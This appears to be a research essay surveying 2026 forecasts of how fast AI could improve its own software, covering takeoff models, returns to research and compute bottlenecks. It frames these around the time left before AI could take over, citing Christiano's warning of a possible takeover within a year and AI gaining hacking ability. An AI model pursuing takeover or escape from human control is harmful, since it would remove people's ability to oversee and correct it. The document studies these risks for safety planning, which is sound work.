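Forecast dates for advanced AI can move earlier without shortening the expected takeoff. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between the two milestones barely changed. Kokotajlo also changed some takeoff inputs, but this had little effect.

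Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid 2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. This is a rough way to forecast a takeoff, because the pace of progress before full automation may be a poor predictor of the pace after it.

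In August the AI Futures Project updated its model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better training method, which the earlier model had left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which makes them more likely. The group clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they describe how long the window would last if nobody tried to lengthen it.

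A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, dealt with the gaps in the model more bluntly. Halstead allowed for AI speeding up chip production by giving each simulation a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays. These are sensible guesses, but they show how directly a forecaster's judgment can determine the forecast length of a takeoff.

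In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led forecasters to change their arrival dates sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

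All of the post's co-authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The co-authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If both arrived in 2027, the gap between them would be less than a year. But these two forecasts don't show how long the gap would typically be. Subtracting one median date from the other wouldn't show this either, because the two medians can come from different simulations.

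Early arrival may go with a fast takeoff, though the evidence is indirect. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all simulations had a ratio as aggressive as the one behind *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of those that automated coding to a superhuman standard in 2027. Inputs that make AI more useful to researchers before full automation tend to make it more useful afterwards too. Kokotajlo was not sure this link holds, because a later takeoff would begin with far more chips already in place and might therefore be extremely fast.

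### Why several estimates come to about a year

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra gives a default of twelve months between automated AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. The window for using AI labor on safety could open before that period starts and close well before it ends.

Later in the year, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a comparable countdown might already have started. If the acceleration METR found feeds on itself, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument begins with how much AI must be helping researchers for the overall pace of progress to double.

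Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If AI speeds up only software, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, or about 2.7 times as fast if it normally accounts for 60% of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because METR's estimate is uncertain. Software research needs both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's estimate for today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

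This striking match is weaker evidence than it seems. If labor mattered less than chips, the same doubling would require much more than ten times the labor. A large speedup today also doesn't show how fast the speedup will grow, and that growth rate would determine how long the takeoff lasts.

A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more direct estimate of the window. The commenter finds it plausible that AI will be at least very helpful for safety work for more than half a year to a year, if people draw out its abilities reasonably well. This is almost exactly the period after the opening threshold. However, the commenter was describing futures that turn out well, so the figure is better read as a condition for success than as a forecast of the typical case.

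Others in the discussion disagreed about how much a longer window would help. One thought that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Another doubted that a longer window would change the essay's conclusion. A third compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, its owners learn to handle it while it is small and must hope that the same methods work once it can burn the city down. The reply was that lessons often carry over to new conditions, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who expects the methods to fail has to say which differences between weak and strong AI would cause the failure. This disagreement matters because extra time below the closing threshold is worth much less if nothing learned there holds above it.

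According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. This is notable because Christiano wrote a well-known argument for slow takeoff. If the window for measurable safety work had opened by August 2026, when Chen and colleagues published their results, a takeover between May and November 2027 would close it after about 9 to 15 months. Christiano is warning of a possibility, though, and may not think a takeover that soon is the most likely outcome.

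Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted to METR's findings and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also distinguishes visible takeover from the *point of no return*, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. People could pass that point without noticing, and a plan for the window would then fail even though the people who made it believed they had months left.

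### A simpler model and an older one

In February 2026, the researcher Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wanted a forecast that was easier to understand and depended less on the time-horizon trend. One disputed input about that trend could move the AI Futures Model's predicted date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

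In Kwa's model, AI automates a growing share f of AI research, while people concentrate on what remains:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labor, C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ determine how much each matters. Automating half of the work doubles the effective amount of human labor, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. But labor has steeply diminishing returns. With α at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in effective labor raises research output only about threefold. The rest of the growth has to come from computing power, which Kwa expects to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

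Kwa assumes that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. If the window opened at around 50% automation and closed at around 99%, it would last for years. But Kwa is forecasting when AI will automate research, not takeoff. The model leaves out superhuman research taste, which Kwa warns could make takeoff faster, and assumes that AI never automates the last small part of the work. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, so the model shouldn't be used as evidence that takeoff will be slow.

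Kwa's model may also be out of date. Cotra estimates a tenfold gain in labor for November 2026, which corresponds to about 90% automation in Kwa's formula. The two define labor differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests much faster automation than the model's median path.

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model is now mainly of historical interest. As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson divided the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks, then estimated how much more computing power and better software AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The model therefore measures takeoff from an earlier point than most later forecasts do, probably closer to when the window opens. With Davidson's settings, it predicted AI able to do almost everything in 2040. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the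 same model with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson did not claim that the model accurately described progress after full automation, the part of takeoff that people now argue about most.

### The case for slower change

Some forecasters expect AI's capabilities to take longer to develop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Patel has moved toward the faster view, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within months or a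 couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

A good argument for slower progress is that AI research, like alignment research, partly depends on judgment that nobody can score quickly. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Model to test this idea. The adaptation separates judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale from judging whether the score reflects anything of real value. Judgment about scale improves at the original model's rate because AI gets good feedback on it, while judgment about value improves at a sixth of that rate. In the adapted model, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds of judgment improve equally fast.

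Some evidence supports treating checkable and hard-to-check work separately. In preliminary results that the AI Futures Project cites, Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers' taste on tasks with checkable answers, but it scored near chance on TASTE. Slower progress on hard-to-check work would delay the window's close, but it would also delay the window's opening for alignment theory, which needs this kind of judgment.

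The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Cotra thinks this kind of forecasting, checked over time, may be the most flexible tool available. For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

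This forecast is about capability, and it deserves weight because the respondents are not a small group that has spent years thinking about intelligence explosions. But they answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The milestone is also demanding, since a single occupation that is hard for AI could delay it for years. AI that was superb at hacking and AI research but mediocre at teaching could be dangerous long before then.

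Other slow views concern AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Part of their case concerns capability, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

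This view has considerable historical support. Cotra leans the other way, but describes the skeptics' case in the 80,000 Hours interview. Rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, radio, television, computers and the internet. People predicted that many of these technologies would greatly accelerate growth, but the rate stayed about the same. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why the usual delays won't apply.

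People can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree widely about their effects. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) recalls a panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, yet eight of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. Cotra therefore proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI automated all their intellectual work.

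Slow social change raises the threshold at which the window closes, because AI has fewer routes to taking over when few organizations have connected it to important systems. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals, banks or ministries to adopt it. Slow institutions would also delay agreements between rivals and defenses against engineered disease. So the window inside the leading companies could be short even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the economy.

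The main forecasts cover quite different distances:

| Forecast | Start point | End point | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Dec 2025 |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace, Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 18 months | Feb 2026 |
| Cotra, 80,000 Hours | Automated AI research | Uncontrollable superintelligence | About 12 months | 2026 |
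| Extrapolation by Cotra | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Nov 2026 |
| Commenter, *The Problem* | AI very helpful for safety | None given | Over 6 to 12 months | 2025 |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Possible AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | Nov 2026 |
| Kwa, METR | 25–50% of AI research automated | 99% automated | About 6 years | Feb 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical work | 21 to 24 years | June 2026 |

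### Which inputs are data

Forecasters can measure some of what they need, including benchmark scores, time horizons, company revenue and past growth in computing power. They also have historical data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at various skills, which the AI Futures Project uses to estimate how fast research taste will improve. But forecasters have to use judgment to apply those data to research taste, and to decide what score would count as an Automated Coder. In April, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

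Even estimates of how much AI speeds up work today are partly guesses. In its August update, the AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought selection effects had biased those figures downward. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 4 times in an April survey, and probably overestimated it. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times. In his projection, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder arrives when the speedup reaches 20, which would take about 21 months. Starting from 1.2 would take about 33 months and starting from 4 about 13, so the choice of starting value alone can move the arrival date by about 20 months.

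Forecasts of takeoff length depend even more on judgment, because there are no data from a period when AI did all the research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge in the following year. Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours and describes its inputs as educated guesses. Cotra's figure of twelve months and the panel's dates are also judgments, though informed ones.

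METR's assessment supplied better evidence about the period before full automation. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their November update, and Cotra and Patel both rely on it, so their forecasts are far from independent. The central estimate, a doubling, is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest.

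## How would AI that improves its own software shorten the window?

AI that improves its own software would shorten the window most if each improvement made the next one come sooner. This requires the research labor that AI supplies to grow faster than new improvements become harder to find, and published estimates disagree on whether it would. But even if software progress slowed down over time, it could start so fast that the window would last only months.

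### A race between labor and difficulty

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the race between a growing AI workforce and increasingly difficult research with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, because two AIs need three months to write the six papers and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18.

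Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half, and each later doubling is a quarter shorter than the one before. In this simple model, an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up whenever a doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

Economists describe the same race with an equation. If S is the level of software and L is the amount of research labor, then

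growth rate of S ∝ L^λ × S^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the labor makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the labor comes from the software itself. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor, so S can stand in for L:

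growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. The *returns to software research*, r = λ/β, turn this condition into a single number. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and growth speeds up when it is above 1. Since β = λ/r, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ(1 − 1/r))

Eth and Davidson's calculations ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), where research also needs chips for experiments. They therefore multiply λ by α, the weight of labor relative to those chips. The formula is otherwise unchanged, so their r equals λ/β only if α is 1.

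For a worked example, suppose λ is 0.5, the first doubling of software takes one month, and growth stays constant within each doubling:

| r | First five doublings | Next five doublings | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 months | 2.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 6.0 months | 9.2 months | 15.2 months |

If the window opened at the start and closed after ten doublings, it would last 6.3, 10 or 15.2 months, depending on r. If AI could help with alignment theory only after five doublings, the window for that work would last 2.3, 5 or 9.2 months. The value of r therefore matters most for the safety work that needs the most capable AI. With r at 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 11 days. A month-long safety review that began at the start of that doubling would finish when the software was about eight times better.

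The starting pace matters as much as r. If the first doubling took two weeks, every figure in the table would roughly halve, and ten doublings would take less than eight months even in the slowing case.

These are doublings of usefulness for AI research. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Ten doublings between the thresholds is only an illustration. The taste-only singularity in the AI Futures Model works similarly, except that only research taste improves.

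### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Eth and Davidson consider a scenario in which AI has automated all AI research and the supply of chips then stops growing. They guess that the extra labor would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Whether the doubling time would keep falling depends on r.

History offers some guidance, because r also describes research by people. If software doubles every 9 months while research effort doubles every 12, r is roughly 12/9, or 1.3. In the study that Eth and Davidson consider most relevant, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

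That figure counts only the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and most of the value of entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips, because researchers made their past discoveries while their supply was growing quickly.

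They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if the chip supply stays fixed and people don't intervene. They were reluctant to publish a number because they didn't want readers to fixate on it.

Software can still improve quickly in the other outcome, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is about a 30-fold improvement within a year, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of AI progress from all sources in 2025. With r at 3, the same five doublings would take about 73 days.

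In a more extreme fizzle, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, which is five years of progress at the 2025 rate. So the window could be short even if r is below 1. Showing that r is below 1 would mainly rule out the last part of the window disappearing in weeks.

### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of the explosion as well as its likelihood. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, and it never pauses to let people understand what is happening or check that it is safe. Like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the scenario assumes that nobody tries to lengthen the window.

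Their simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labor (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speedup comes mostly from asking people. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast when asked directly, and 28 times as fast when asked about each source of speedup separately. A simple growth model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements by then.

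They began their estimate of r with Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each increase in hardware allows, and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Without the last correction, an equally wide range around 1.7 would put the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 74% instead of 58%.

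The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first AI to automate all AI research might take 10,000 times as many computations as a human brain performs while growing up. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold improvement. They expect AI to go well beyond that, because a brain has little data for its size, has to fit inside a skull, and can't share what it has learned by copying itself. They add up rough guesses for such factors and get 6 to 16 successive tenfold improvements in efficiency, each worth about a year of recent progress.

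In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits and reaches zero at them. At the median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered one-sixth of the distance to those limits, or a little under two years' worth of progress. Until then, growth accelerates gently, since each doubling of software raises the growth rate by less than 4%.

Forethought summarizes the results as about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace, but all of the progress would come from software. In the model, software normally accounts for half of progress, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

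That makes it possible to check how much the feedback loop contributes. To fit three years into one, software must improve six times as fast as usual on average. If the initial speedup simply stayed constant, with no feedback and no limits, the model's own range for it would give a 60% chance of reaching that pace. The same calculation works for the other results:

| Progress | Fits into | Full model | Initial speedup alone |
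|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year the two columns nearly match, because simulations that speed up offset those that slow down. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on the guess about how much faster research would go on the first day. The loop matters more over four months, where it doubles the chance of making three years of progress and makes ten years of progress possible. Progress that fast could close the window between two quarterly safety reports.

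Davidson and Houlden also ran a version that begins before full automation, with AI's contribution growing over five years. This is closer to the present, since AI is already speeding up research. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. By their rough calculation, the main model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

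### Why the estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

Newer estimates have not settled whether r is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports figures for language models and vision from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and a range for the earlier study of computer chess. The other figures are those that Eth and Davidson took from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
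|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Vision (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Language models matter most here, and their range is the only one in the table entirely above 1. The reinforcement-learning figure is less relevant because it measures how much data a system needs to learn, while the others measure computing power.

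All of these estimates divide progress by research effort, and both are hard to measure. Researchers often use the number of published papers or authors in a field as a stand-in for effort, but this leaves out work in other fields that the field draws on. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe a lot to research on vision. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies similarly leaves out the university research that the companies draw on. If that research has grown more slowly than the companies have, total effort has also grown more slowly than the companies have, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

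Progress is no easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that detailed records of how software improved over time are rare. Many estimates therefore use an average growth rate over several years, and could miss a recent acceleration, such as one due to the arrival of reasoning models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects differing estimates of how fast, on average, AI's algorithms are becoming more efficient. One estimate has the efficiency of the main training run tripling each year, and another has the efficiency of the whole process growing tenfold each year. If research effort triples each year, the first implies an r of 1 and the second an r of about 2.1. Which estimate is used can therefore determine whether the model predicts steady growth or an explosion.

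Older data also don't capture recent changes in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If this use of computing power counts as research effort, effort has recently grown much faster than the number of staff, and the same progress implies a lower r.

A fixed supply of chips is a larger problem. In a standard growth model, if experiments account for two-thirds of research effort and get no more chips, r falls to about a third of its value. For language models, it drops from 1.89 to 0.63, well into the range where progress fizzles out. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3. Which cut is more accurate depends on how well AI labor can substitute for chips, the main question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence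 Explosion?* (2025).

Finally, economists designed the growth equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion might multiply research labor a thousandfold in a year or two. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers there are, but the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. It therefore implies that a huge workforce would make huge progress almost immediately.

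### Do formal models make guesses look like evidence?

One reader of Davidson and Houlden's forecast complained that it was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs could justify. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better learning algorithms could make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain, and the reader asked why the range didn't extend to 300 times, or 3 million. People who only skim a long paper with equations and a simulation might think it contains much more evidence than it does, and some might then base important decisions on its headline numbers.

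Davidson agreed that the estimate was especially ungrounded and that a much wider range would be reasonable. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, then had others review the guesses. He also dropped the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as an estimate of how dramatic the explosion would be. But he denied that the model was complicated, since its core is four lines of code. He argued that leaving out the simulation would only have made it harder to see what the guesses implied and stopped other people from trying their own.

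Davidson took another reader's suggestion and raised the upper limit on how far software could improve beyond human learning from 10 tenfold gains to 16. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed. The chance of fitting ten years into one rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of fitting more than 15 years into four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

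This test supports both sides. The model showed which conclusions depend on the weakest guess, and a verbal argument probably wouldn't have. But the conclusions that changed are about the most dangerous outcomes, and the paper has little evidence to limit them. For planning around the window, the 60% figure is more stable than the 20% figure, although it depends on the guess about the initial speedup. The 20% figure is better read as a sign that the paper's evidence could not rule out something extreme.

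### More researchers or better ones?

The growth equation treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems wrong, and it matters because a company with automated researchers would have a vast number of them.

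Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks sooner, but research is still held up until people finish the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

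To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and data on how long tasks take people. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power. Even so, the estimated returns to capability are above the required threshold of 1, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

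For efficiency, the returns to research are much closer to the level needed to keep growth from slowing. Efficiency has been growing at about the same rate as the research staff of leading companies, which gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed.

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs cover a range of published estimates without saying how likely each one is. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Efficiency is also the most worth measuring, because an explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but happens 85% of the time in the fifth where it grows fastest.

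In 37% of simulations, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. This may be the best case for using AI on safety, because AI would take over more and more kinds of research, perhaps including much safety research, while the software-only loop gradually lost speed. Even then, a long window isn't guaranteed, because the model keeps the number of chips fixed, while real companies will keep buying more.

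Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves its own software enough for the process to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, which is three-fifths of the required gain.

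They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the effect has been growing. They published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The acceleration METR found is consistent with a loop that is getting stronger, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

If the loop takes off, it may not improve all of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at tasks with checkable results, such as optimizing algorithms, while its broader abilities lag behind. This would resemble the "unlucky ordering" that Cotra worries about. AI could also reach the closing threshold sooner, because hacking has fairly checkable results too.

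The acceleration might also come in spurts. AI may be good at improving one part of the training process and bad at improving another, and the easier part can only improve so much. For example, if the code on a company's chips already runs at half its maximum speed, even a perfect programmer can only double it. Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the harder part. A stall between the two thresholds would give people extra months with useful AI that is still safe to use. But people inside a company might find it hard to tell whether a stall will last a year or end with the next model.

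## Would limited computing power keep the window open longer?

Limited computing power would probably keep the window open longer, but researchers disagree about whether it would slow a takeoff from the start or only near the end. It slows progress because AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of chips. They may then have to train a new model to benefit from what they found, which can take months for the most powerful systems.

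### How far extra labor can go

Automating AI research gives a company far more research labor without giving it more chips. How much this speeds up research depends on how well labor can stand in for computing power. Economists often model such substitution with the formula

R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the pace of research, L is labor, K is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the weight of labor. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is below 0, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the pace of research. At 0, the formula becomes R = L^α × K^(1 − α), which has no ceiling, though extra labor brings diminishing returns. Above 0, labor replaces chips more easily still.

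If α is 0.5 and L and K both start at 1, R also starts at 1. If L then grows while K stays fixed and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Unlimited labor therefore speeds up research by a factor of at most 4 if ρ is −0.5, and at most 32 if ρ is −0.2.

| Labor | Pace if ρ = −0.5 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
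| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at ten times the labor. Cotra thinks AI companies are already near that point, so the acceleration to date is about as consistent with a low ceiling as with no ceiling.

The cases separate later in a takeoff. Suppose software doubles in efficiency every six months today, and full automation then multiplies research labor by 100. Each further doubling of software doubles the labor again, the number of chips stays fixed, and the window lasts for ten doublings:

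| ρ | Length if all doublings are equally hard | Length if each is 20% harder than the last |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 months | 41 months |
| −0.2 | 5.6 months | 12 months |
| 0 | 2.0 months | 3.2 months |

If ρ is −0.5 and discoveries get harder, the tenth doubling takes almost eight months, longer than a doubling takes today, because research has nearly reached its maximum pace by then and can't speed up enough to offset the added difficulty. If ρ is 0, the tenth doubling takes about four days.

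### Estimates of substitution

Nobody has a good measurement of ρ for AI research. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A value of −0.4, based on American manufacturing, would limit AI research to about six times its current pace.

Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The economists' estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize around whatever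 they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the lowest estimates, but they don't establish a particular higher one. The ceiling also depends on α, the weight given to computing power, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, set it at about two-thirds. That would lower the ceiling from 4 to 2.25 if ρ is −0.5, and from 32 to 7.6 if ρ is −0.2.

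In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute between labor and computing power. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company for one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so labor could easily replace chips and there would be no ceiling.

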